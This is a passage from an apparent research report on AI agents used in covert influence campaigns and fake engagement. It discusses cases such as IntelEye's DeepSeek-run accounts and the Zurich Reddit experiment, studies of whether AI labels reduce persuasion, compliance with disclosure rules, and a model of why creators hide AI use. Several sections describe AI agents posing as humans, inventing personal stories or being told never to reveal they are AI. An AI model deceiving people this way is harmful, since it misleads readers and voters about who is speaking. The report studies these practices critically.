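The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, confirmed much of this. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, an account of the investigation, reports that IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave control of them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, but Sellek said they weren't very successful. A US official had instead said that the agents created thousands of accounts themselves. The two versions would leave different evidence, because a company that buys accounts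 has a supplier and presumably a record of the purchase.

Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. He described the work as "defensive research and testing" to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and to improve detection. Some facts fit this explanation, since a firm working for Netanyahu or his opponents would have little reason to argue both sides, and someone studying detection would want to know how many accounts survive.

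However, posting on both sides could also be a way to build an audience among all sorts of voters, inflame an argument for its own sake, or demonstrate a product to potential clients. And research on live accounts still reaches real voters, just as the Zurich experiment reached real forum members. OpenAI had used a safer method for this kind of research, testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview without posting there.

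IntelEye could strengthen its case by producing a research plan written beforehand, evidence that it warned the platforms, or findings that helped someone detect such accounts. Without these, its defence is hard to distinguish from what a firm running a covert campaign would say. No one has publicly identified a client, so it isn't clear that there was a sponsor to hold responsible.

About nine-tenths of the accounts IntelEye bought didn't work, so whoever sold them probably did well. Account sellers are easy to find but rarely face penalties. In *#PuppetMaster*, a report for the research firm Graphika, Fulde-Hardy (2026) traced Facebook accounts in a Chinese influence operation called Spamouflage to a seller that mainly used the name Salva Store. The seller was probably based in Bangladesh and advertised openly, including on 47 YouTube channels. A business like that can supply both political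 operators and headphone marketers without asking what they intend to post.

### X's 200,000 bots

Platforms have an interest in how these stories sound, so outsiders need to check their figures. In August 2026 X announced that its safety team had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), X said about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, were posting about American AI and energy policy, including complaints about electricity prices and cartoons of greedy data centre operators, but it didn't name the accounts.

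*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended X accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Searching for a single hashtag could have missed other posts, but Linvill concluded that "No real humans saw these posts about data centers".

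In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta points out that X hasn't explained what the other 199,800 accounts did. She used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, when Twitter gave outside researchers data on the accounts it removed. In one 2022 release, six Chinese and Iranian networks had produced 705,864 tweets about the US midterm elections, 84% of which received no likes. She adds that a platform's technical data may show that a network operates from China without establishing who runs it or whether the government directs it.

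The claims of bot activity had some basis, since OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) had described similar activity by users probably based in China nearly three months earlier. But many Americans object to data centres for their own reasons. If politicians blame 200,000 bots for that opposition, they accuse real people of being fake. Inflated bot counts can cause this harm even when the bots have no effect.

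### Who was exposed, and who paid

The table leaves out X's network because nobody has publicly identified its operator. It includes TruHeight, the supplement seller whose contractor ran 176 bot profiles, because its case ended the opposite way from the net neutrality case.

| Campaign | What exposed or proved it | Who paid | Who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband industry's comments | Complaints about stolen names, then emails and invoices | Six contractors, about $5 million | The sponsors |
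| Student's comments | The attorney general's investigation | Nobody | The student |
| Devumi | A newspaper investigation | The seller, $250,000 | The customers |
| Sunday Riley | A leaked email | Nobody | The company and its founder |
| TruHeight | Emails between founder and contractor helped prove it | The sponsor, $750,000 | The contractor |
| Zurich experiment | The researchers' own disclosure | Nobody; the project leader got a warning | The university |
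| Chinese and Iranian agents | Intelligence agencies, platforms and researchers | Nobody, as far as is known | The states |
| IntelEye | Platforms and US intelligence | Nobody, as far as is known | The company and its account seller |

Penalties depended more on written evidence and legal powers than on the size of the deception. TruHeight's founder had discussed the bots in emails, so the FTC could show that he knew about them. The broadband companies had paid for a far larger fraud, but the attorney general couldn't show that they knew about it. Sunday Riley's founder had given the orders in writing but paid nothing, because the regulator had no suitable fine to impose. Nobody has reported a fine for any of the campaigns run by AI agents.

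This small set of cases includes only campaigns that became known, so it can't show how often operators go undetected. For example, the Zurich experiment was among the most persuasive of these campaigns, and the public learned of it only through a confession.

### What changes when no human writes the posts

Older campaigns needed people, who could reveal what they knew. Sunday Riley had to involve its staff, and someone apparently from inside the company leaked the email. The broadband industry needed at least half a dozen contractors, each of which kept records. An operator with a few hundred agents may need no staff. The agents' instructions would be excellent evidence, perhaps better than emails, because they would record exactly what the operator wanted. But an operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can keep those instructions private and delete them. Investigators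 may have more success tracing payments, since somebody still has to pay for the agents' servers and accounts.

Agents also leave fewer clues in the posts themselves. Schneier on Security (2021) noted that New York's fake comments were discovered because the attack was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce millions of comments that seem genuine. An agent doesn't need to steal a dead person's name or paste the same paragraph thousands of times. So far the warning has been only partly borne out, since the campaigns of 2026 could vary their wording endlessly but were still crude enough to attract attention. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion.

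With AI agents, the most important change for liability may be that contractors can claim ignorance, which only sponsors could do before. New York could penalise the lead generators because they had made up the responses themselves. Suppose an industry group now hires a firm to "build public support", and the firm gives its AI agents the same instruction. If the agents invent supporters, the group can say it knew nothing about the firm's methods, and the firm can say it never told the agents to lie. In the United States, the fake-review rule largely prevents this defence for product reviews, because a business that creates a fake review is liable whether or not it knew the review was fake. In the net neutrality case, the sponsors escaped penalties because nobody could prove what they knew, and a contractor whose agents file comments with a regulator could try the same defence.

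## Does disclosure change how readers respond?

Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that people read a message differently once they know an AI wrote it. Experiments only partly support this. An AI label often makes people rate a post as less accurate or less authentic, but it seldom reduces how much the post changes their opinions. Telling people that a system is trying to persuade them seems to reduce that effect more.

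### A chatbot with three levels of disclosure

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most direct test, which ran in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Each of 1,500 UK adults rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated the policy again. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that persuasion was its goal. All participants knew that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy.

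The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups that differed only in what appeared around the chat. The control group saw no disclosure. The AI-label group had to spend at least ten seconds on a page with the EU's "AI generated" badge, and a banner then repeated the message throughout the chat. The intent group saw the same badge and a warning that the chatbot was meant to change their opinion. They also saw the position it would argue for and its actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

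Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the AI-label group and 6.3 in the intent group.

An ordinary significance test can't show that the AI label had no effect, because a study may miss a real difference if its sample is too small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore also used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat the two groups as practically equivalent if they differed by less than 3.7 points in either direction. The data ruled out both a reduction and an increase larger than that. They estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The label could still have cut persuasion by about 2 points, or a sixth of the total, but probably not by much more.

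In the AI-label group, 97.8% of participants remembered the label, but it gave them little new information. In every group, including the control group, which saw no label, 98% to 99% of people said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the control group falsely remembered a label.

The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by an estimated 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People in the intent group silently argued back more, found the chatbot more manipulative and felt colder towards it, but were barely angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the control group, although the study required everyone to complete two rounds, whereas readers outside it could scroll past.

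The intent group also rated the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. Each difference was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The AI label had neither effect.

The experiment can't show which part of the intent disclosure mattered. Learning that a chatbot was told to hide its goal may put people off more than the goal itself does. A campaign that gave its chatbot no such instruction would have a milder disclosure to make, which might reduce its persuasiveness less and so give readers less protection.

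Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that their result may not apply to posts in feeds, where people "may otherwise not know who or what produced the content". An AI label on a forum post could give readers information they didn't already have.

### When readers can't tell who is writing

An experiment with written messages partly answers that objection. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author.

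Without a label, 39% of readers thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the others were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% believed an AI had written it. The label therefore changed many readers' beliefs about who wrote the message, but it had almost no effect on how much the message persuaded them. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). So the label's failure in the chatbot experiment can't be entirely due to people already knowing what they were talking to.

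The label in this experiment was rather flattering, though, because it described an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, which few real labels would do. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies that most people hadn't thought much about. Older participants did respond about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

Neither experiment tested an AI that posed as a human in conversation, as many persuasive agents do. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Its 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, then discussed it with a model that tried to change their mind. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others were told it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for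 other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and the supposed expert. The deception didn't convince everyone in the expert group, where 45% clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method and got a different result. Their 554 participants had negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines, and those in the two debate groups each argued with a chatbot about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To make the chatbot seem human, they added delays and occasional spelling mistakes. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people told they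 were talking to an AI and 13 among those told it was a human. People also considered the supposed human more neutral.

The researchers suggest that people care more about who is speaking when their own health is involved, and that the public has become warier of chatbots. Both explanations are plausible, but differences in study design may also explain some of the gap. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group under the human label, while Boissin and colleagues kept such people in their main analysis. Older research also points to a small difference at most. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, in which AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, although AI had less effect on people's intentions.

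If Ballot and colleagues are right, an honest AI label could reduce an agent's persuasiveness more when the agent poses as a nurse than when it has no persona. The label would replace a trusted human identity instead of just identifying an anonymous source.

### Labels on headlines and posts

Labels have clearer effects on how people judge the content itself. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note reduced perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for it.

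This may explain why earlier research seemed to disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. But people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion. Wang and colleagues found a small version of this within a single experiment, where readers trusted the labelled article less but supported its policy just as much.

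Labels have larger effects on posts with images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg et al., 2025) found that labeling posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in their main claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share them by somewhat less. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), 877 German Instagram users saw 12 imitation posts, half with real photographs and half with AI images that had circulated online. A label reduced belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations. Larger effects for images make sense because an AI-generated photograph of a boxer holding a flag isn't evidence that he held one, while an AI-written argument for basic income may be as good as a human one.

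In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) had 433 people in China rate eight AI-written science posts about food safety and disease, laid out like posts on the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated known rumours. A red notice saying that an AI had generated the text lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised those of false posts by about 0.7. With the notice, people rated true and false posts about equally credible. Lin and Zhang think that Chinese readers may associate AI with objectivity, which would make a confidently worded rumour seem more credible. Alternatively, the notice may have made people less sure of their own judgement and pushed their ratings towards the middle. The experiment used only eight posts, so it needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

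These experiments differ in how closely they resemble an encounter with a persuasive agent on a public platform:

| Experiment | What people saw | Human identity | Could it reply? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chat from a campaign | None | Yes | Change in opinion |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Short policy argument | "Policy expert" in one group | No | Change in opinion |
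| Boissin and colleagues | Chat about a belief | "Expert" in one group | Yes | Change in belief |
| Ballot and colleagues | Chat about a health belief | Student, journalist or social worker in one group | Yes | Change in belief |
| Wang and colleagues | News article | None | No | Perceived accuracy |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Image posts | Name and photo blurred | No | Belief that the event happened |
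| Lin and Zhang | Text posts | Name and photo removed | No | Credibility |

Lin and Zhang's posts look the most like an agent's, but they didn't argue for a product or a vote. The messages used by Gallegos and colleagues are closer in content to a political comment. The experiment by Ballot and colleagues comes closest to an agent that answers objections under a false identity. Nobody in these experiments came across a named account while scrolling, read its biography and watched other people agree with it.

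### Why the aim matters more than the author

Friestad and Wright's 1994 theory of persuasion knowledge could explain the chatbot results. People learn over their lives how others try to influence them. When they recognise an attempt, they use this knowledge to cope with it, for example by looking for flaws in the argument or asking what the speaker stands to gain. If they don't recognise the attempt, they take the message as ordinary information. Readers can't learn from the label "An AI wrote this" whether anybody wants something from them.

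In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the intent disclosure made people noticeably more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, while the AI label didn't. That fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the researchers measured this awareness after opinions had changed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also supports this explanation, since it found that people warned that a chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive, even though they knew all along that it was a chatbot.

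An older study by Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017) tested the label "Sponsored" on Facebook posts. The label helped people recognise an advertisement when a celebrity had posted it, but did little when a brand had, presumably because people already expect brands to advertise. Dana, the invented hobbyist who praises headphones on a forum, is more like the celebrity. Forum members don't expect her to be selling anything, so a sponsorship disclosure could change how they read her posts. The same disclosure would add little to posts from an account in the manufacturer's own name.

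Readers also have to notice a disclosure. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) tested labels on an online article paid for by an advertiser. Fewer than one in ten readers recognised it as advertising. More recognised it when the label used plain words such as "advertising" or "sponsored", and when it was in the middle or at the bottom of the page, because readers tended to skip a label at the top. The chatbot experiment avoided this problem by making people look at the disclosure for ten seconds. Platforms are unlikely to do that for every comment, so a small badge beside an account name will probably have a smaller effect than the modest ones researchers have measured.

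The wording of an AI label affects how people understand it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, cites earlier research in which people understood "AI Generated" as a description of how content was made but took "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Even the neutral term can suggest that AI played a larger role than it did. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes research by Altay and Gilardi in which readers distrusted labelled headlines if the label was undefined or was defined to mean that AI had done everything. Definitions that described a smaller role for AI removed the distrust. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a short, neutral introduction to generative AI weakened their label's effect on perceived accuracy.

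A label that specifies an agent's role, such as "An AI agent wrote and posted this without human review", would be more useful than the word "AI" alone. Many platforms would put the same badge on that post as on one whose human author used AI to fix the grammar.

### Do labels work on stories?

Most of the messages in these experiments relied on evidence, which seems to be where language models are strongest. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of why AI dialogues weaken conspiracy beliefs, linked larger changes in belief to factual argument rather than to storytelling or appeals to empathy. But many agents also tell stories. Accounts in the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment claimed to be an assault survivor and a surrogate mother, among other things.

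Stories persuade people partly through transportation, the feeling of being absorbed in a story. *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* explains that a transported reader pays close attention, imagines the story's world and feels strong emotions towards its characters. Green and Brock, who developed the leading theory of this effect, found that highly transported readers were more likely to adopt a story's values. Researchers measure transportation by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The narrative affected me emotionally," an item from *The As-If Machine* (2026).

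An AI label probably matters more for a personal story than for an argument. If an agent cites a clinical trial of a sleeping aid, readers can look up the trial, and it is no weaker because an AI cited it. If the agent writes that two weeks of capsules cured its insomnia, the only evidence is the experience itself, and a reader who understands the label knows it never happened. Gallegos and colleagues also expect labels to carry a greater penalty when AI imitates personal, human appeals, and they add that labelling rules might discourage people from using AI this way.

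However, transportation could weaken the label's effect. An absorbed reader may not stop to think about what the label implies, or may remember the story and forget the label. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) reported that deepfake videos continued to influence viewers despite transparency warnings. The disclaimers that the FTC tested on testimonials were similarly ineffective.

Labels on fiction seem to make little difference. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and attributed it to a human, an AI or nobody. The attribution had no reliable effect on how much people enjoyed the story, how original they found it or whether they would recommend it, though it strongly affected how long they thought the story had taken to write. But readers don't expect the events in fiction to have happened, so the label doesn't take away anything the story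 depends on.

Accounts of personal experience are a better test. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, people read stories by humans and by ChatGPT and rated how much empathy they felt. Human stories had a small advantage of 0.24 standard deviations when readers didn't know who wrote them, which grew to 0.60 when they did.

The same study also tested ChatGPT stories written to match an experience that the participant had just described. Readers empathized more with these than with stories by real people when they didn't know who had written them. Disclosure removed that advantage, but readers still empathized with the tailored stories about as much as with the human ones. This is probably the most important result for persuasive agents, because an agent can read someone's posting history and invent a matching experience.

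*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) recorded how people reacted when they read stories about a local issue and then learned whether a human or an AI had written them. The AI-generated stories drew on what residents had said. Some readers became uneasy or less trusting when they learned that AI had generated the stories, though many still found them useful. Readers who learned that humans had written theirs often trusted them more. One said the stories were more trustworthy "because they were written by parents."

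None of these studies tested whether a label stops an invented experience from changing someone's mind, which is a separate question from whether it affects empathy or trust. Researchers could give people a first-person story and a factual argument for the same product, with and without an AI label, and compare how much the label reduces the persuasive effect of each. They should also measure persuasion again a few weeks later, when readers may remember the claim but not who made it.

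### Side effects on other people's posts

Labels can also change how people read unlabelled content. Once some posts carry an AI label, readers may assume the others are human-made or true. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, or the implied authenticity effect when it concerns AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect of warning labels on unlabelled content persists even after people learn how the labelling works.

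In the German Instagram experiment, people who had seen labels rated unlabelled images as slightly more authentic (by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the label's direct effect). The increase seems to have been mostly for real photographs, which would be a benefit, but the sample was too small to be certain. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

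Even a small increase in belief in unlabelled AI content can matter if most AI content has no label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the German experiment's labels reduced belief in a labelled AI image by about 0.09 and raised belief in an unlabelled one by about 0.01. If those figures held everywhere, labelling would do more harm than good once there were more than eight or nine unlabelled AI images for every labelled one. This estimate is rough because the 0.01 increase could be due to chance and people might trust labels less if they rarely saw them. But it suggests that a labelling scheme needs fairly good coverage to be worth having, and it shows how operators who hide their agents could benefit from other people's disclosure.

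The other side effect is on those who do disclose. In the experiments with 11,044 people, labels made people less inclined to believe or share posts, even when the claims were true. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with AI images and more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones. These readers apparently mistook the label for a test of truth.

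The penalty can also extend to how readers judge a person's character. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some to AI. The attribution reduced trust only when people believed the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. Most online feeds now mix the two. The dissident lecturer who uses an agent to disguise her writing style could therefore lose readers' trust by labelling her posts, while an operator who doesn't disclose AI use keeps it.

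An intent disclosure could have a similar drawback for honest campaigns. The chatbot in the UK experiment had instructions to use facts and evidence, but the disclosure still halved its effect. If a health agency used such a chatbot to explain measles boosters, the same disclosure might protect people from manipulation but also make them less receptive to accurate advice.

### Is less persuasion the right goal?

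Rauchfleisch and Jungherr judge disclosures mainly by whether they reduce persuasion and make people more alert to it. By that standard, the intent disclosure succeeded but the AI label did not. They argue that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed, so a rule that requires disclosing only the use of AI does not address the main problem.

There is a strong case against judging labels only by how much they reduce persuasion. By that measure, the best label would be the most alarming one, even if it was unfair. A good argument should still persuade people after they learn that an AI made it. People may also want to know that they are talking to a machine for reasons unrelated to their opinion of a policy. They may not want to spend an evening arguing with software, or to comfort a grieving stranger who doesn't exist. Gallegos and colleagues accept that labels can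 help people decide what to read, although they didn't test this.

If the purpose of disclosure is to inform readers, researchers should measure what readers know, and the same experiments then lead to different conclusions. By this measure, the label used by Gallegos and colleagues worked well, raising the share of readers who thought an AI had written the message from 31% to 94.6%. The label in the chatbot experiment still achieved almost nothing, because nearly everyone already knew they were dealing with an AI. Labels should help most where people are most often wrong, such as when an agent has a human name and a convincing biography.

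Supporters of an AI label can reasonably say that readers are entitled to the information even if it changes nobody's vote. But that right doesn't settle whether a label should disclose the AI, the sponsor or the aim. Labels also have drawbacks, because true posts lose credibility and unlabelled ones gain it. Supporters would need better evidence than these experiments provide to present the label as a defence against manipulation.

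## Do operators and platforms follow disclosure rules?

The best evidence on how often people leave off required labels comes from human influencers, who have had to label paid posts for years and often don't. Operators of AI agents have similar reasons not to disclose, and many have less to lose if someone notices.

### Human influencers

In February 2024 the European Commission and consumer authorities from 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland published the results of a check on 576 influencers. They found that 97% posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it as advertising, according to *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*, a copy of the announcement on the site of ICPEN, an international network of consumer agencies. The influencers had some warning, because the Commission had announced the checks the previous October in *Commission and consumer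 authorities look into business practices of influencers* (2023).

The 20% is a share of influencers, not of posts, so it doesn't mean that four out of five advertisements had no label. An influencer who labelled nine advertisements and forgot the tenth would presumably have failed the check. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, cautioned that the check wasn't representative of the whole industry.

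The authorities had trouble establishing the legal identity of some influencers. They judged that 78% of the influencers were engaged in commercial activity, but only 36% had registered as traders, and 30% gave no company details such as an address or registration number. The authorities selected 358 influencers for further investigation.

More recent British figures, which count advertisements, come from *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025) by the ASA, the country's advertising regulator. It covers a random sample of Instagram and TikTok accounts with at least 50,000 followers. Reviewers identified 769 likely advertisements from 2024 and found that 438 (57%) were adequately disclosed. The true rate is probably a little lower, because the reviewers gave influencers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases and would have missed paid posts that lacked clues such as discount codes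 or tagged brands.

The ASA also rechecked 122 accounts it had monitored for a 2021 report. They disclosed 49% of their advertisements in 2024, up from 35% in the earlier monitoring. The regulator credits part of the improvement to its monitoring and enforcement, although it changed its methods between the two checks. Repeated checks seem to help, but they depend on the same person still using the same account three years later.

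Compliance was much lower in the ASA's latest measurement, *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026). Only 20% of 276 travel advertisements from November 2025 had an adequate label, and 69% had no label. The ASA chose travel because the sector had done badly in the earlier report, so this doesn't show that disclosure is declining overall.

Misunderstanding explains some of the failures, since a number of influencers wrote "gifted" or "hosted", which the ASA doesn't accept. But in the larger report, about four-fifths of the inadequately disclosed advertisements included no attempt at disclosure. *Across Platforms and Languages* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2024) analysed 292,315 posts by Dutch influencers and found that influencers with bigger followings weren't necessarily more compliant.

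Influencers may also overestimate how much engagement they lose by labelling an advertisement. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram (2024)* compared labelled advertisements with unlabelled ones that a model had identified. The labelled ones got more engagement in Brazil and less in Germany and the United States, and overall the study found that they did not necessarily get much less. Influencers choose which advertisements to label, though, so the comparison can't show what would happen if they labelled the rest.

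An AI agent could easily comply more often than these people, because it doesn't forget and one line in its instructions could put a label on every post. But it would follow an instruction never to identify as AI just as consistently, and OpenClaw's sample standing order includes one. Agents will probably make compliance more uniform within each operation, with nearly every post labelled or nearly none, so the average compliance rate will depend on what operators want.

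### What platforms ask users to disclose

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms. Of these, 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content, and 14 had a rule or recommendation about users disclosing it. The pages date from April to June 2025, before the EU's labelling duties applied, so some platforms may have changed their rules since.

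The 14 platforms differ a good deal in what they want labelled:

| What users should label | Platforms | Does it reach an agent's text post? |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-generated content | OnlyFans, Pixabay | Yes |
| Work in which AI played a significant part | DeviantArt, Medium, Pixiv | Generally yes |
| Realistic content that could mislead people | Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo, YouTube | Usually not |
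| AI-generated content in political advertisements | Reddit | Only in advertisements |
| AI content, as a recommendation only | Behance, Flickr | No duty |

Only six of the 14 platforms limit the duty to realistic content, but they include several of the largest. Their rules mainly cover images, audio and video that people could mistake for real recordings. If Dana, the invented hobbyist, appears on Instagram in a lifelike AI-generated video, the marketing firm has to label it. If Dana only writes comments about headphones, the firm probably doesn't have to label them, although readers could be just as wrong about who wrote them.

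Two other platforms ban AI-written contributions instead of labelling them. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, bans AI-generated text everywhere except in users' own profiles. Yelp doesn't let people use AI tools even to revise a review. Yelp's rule is stricter than any of the labelling laws, and a real customer who used a chatbot to correct her grammar would break it.

When users don't label AI content, platforms mostly add the label themselves. Thirteen say they do this, while only five (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Vimeo and YouTube) mention penalties for users who repeatedly fail to disclose. Nine platforms look for marks that image and video generators leave in a file, which does little to detect AI-written text pasted into a comment. TikTok was the only platform that told users how to report undisclosed AI content, and it grouped such reports with those of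 harmful deepfakes and general misinformation.

A platform's published policy also doesn't show how the platform behaves. Audits of whether platforms display the provenance data they receive belong with the evidence on provenance marks.

### Rules for automated accounts

An agent that writes plain text can escape most of the content rules above but still break a rule against bots, which applies to the account rather than the post. The r/changemyview forum, for example, had rules against both bots and undisclosed AI comments when University of Zurich researchers posted there.

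Mastodon consists of many independently run servers whose administrators set their own rules, including rules on bots. Some servers welcome agents whose accounts carry Mastodon's "automated" label, while others don't. Szell (2026), who helps run a server for data scientists, reported on August 30 that AI bots had driven attempted sign-ups up by more than 1,000% within weeks. The server added the rule "Only human users" to make its policy explicit, although Szell said the bots wouldn't care.

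The rule may still be useful, since a moderator can remove an agent without first deciding whether its posts are spam. But it won't stop an agent from signing up, and agents that follow it may still cause trouble. In March a moderator of another Mastodon server, who posts as proprietor (2026), wrote that even the agents labelled "automated" behaved like spammers, with one or two exceptions.

Agents from the company iLands did much the same by email that September. People create agents on its platform, and the agents then look for paid work to cover their running costs. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen sales pitches in three days. In one, "Leo Ashford" corrected a myth repeated in a poem on the author's error page, introduced itself as an AI agent and offered research for a fee. *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes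 another agent, Valdris, which asked a games site for access to its announcements section to advertise a five-page *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure.

Many of these agents disclosed that they were AI, and several said openly that they wanted money, but the recipients were still annoyed. In *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, Koebler (2026) quotes a philosopher who received about 40 such emails in a week, most of which mentioned his research before asking for a donation or paid work. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to him, announced that the emails now had an unsubscribe option, and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails."

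Tang's statement may well be true, but it leaves nobody who admits to having decided on the emails. An honest AI label doesn't identify who made such a decision. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Schneier reproduces a message from an agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The agent openly described its task and its rules, which included never claiming to be human in certain circumstances and not borrowing its operator's identity. The second rule sensibly prevents impersonation, but the opening of the message also doesn't name the operator.

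Some Mastodon servers have had more success by making people apply for an account. In September, proprietor (2026) described sign-up spam on other servers, connected it to the iLands reports, and credited the approval requirement with keeping it away. But a persistent operator can get past an application form. *The future of forums is lies, I guess*, written by a server operator in July 2025, describes plausible applications that were probably written by a language model. The accounts then posted links to a market research company's reports. One post treated a report on the interior design market as a source of decorating tips, which suggests that no person had read the report or the post.

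### Why concealment pays

People who rely heavily on AI may not feel they have anything to disclose. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people about imaginary pieces of writing. Readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. When a writer let the AI lead instead of steering it, readers saw more need for disclosure, but writers saw less. None of the scenarios involved advertising or politics. If the pattern holds there, the operators who supervise their agents least will be the least inclined to label the output, even though readers will most want a label in those cases.

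Financial incentives can have the same effect. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) built a mathematical model of a platform such as YouTube. Each creator produces one item and can make it without AI, use AI and disclose that, or use AI and conceal that. The platform takes a share *r* of the revenue and can penalise creators it catches concealing their use of AI.

An item made by a person has a quality of 1 and costs *c* to produce. An AI item has quality *v* and costs only a fraction *δ* of that. Viewers value a labelled AI item at a fraction *f* of its quality, and *f* varies between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others. The platform detects AI with probability *β*. If it catches a creator who concealed AI use, viewers discount the item by a further factor *k* and the creator pays a penalty *p*. The creator's expected payoffs are:

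| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| No AI | (1 − *r*) − *c* |
| Concealed AI | (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc* |
| Disclosed AI | (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc* |

Suppose AI content is as good as human content (*v* = 1), a label halves its value (*f* = 0.5), the platform catches 60% of concealed items, and getting caught removes a fifth of the remaining value (*k* = 0.8). A disclosed item is worth 0.5. A concealed item is worth 1 if it escapes detection and 0.4 if it is caught, which averages 0.64. The creator gains by concealing unless the penalty for getting caught is more than about 23% of a human-made item's value.

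With the same figures, a creator whose audience still values labelled content at 77% or more would disclose even without a penalty for nondisclosure. This may apply to many factual arguments, since experiments have found that an AI label barely makes them less persuasive. A story from an invented customer probably loses more from a label, so the agents with the most misleading content have the strongest reason to hide that they are AI.

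#### When a heavier penalty backfires

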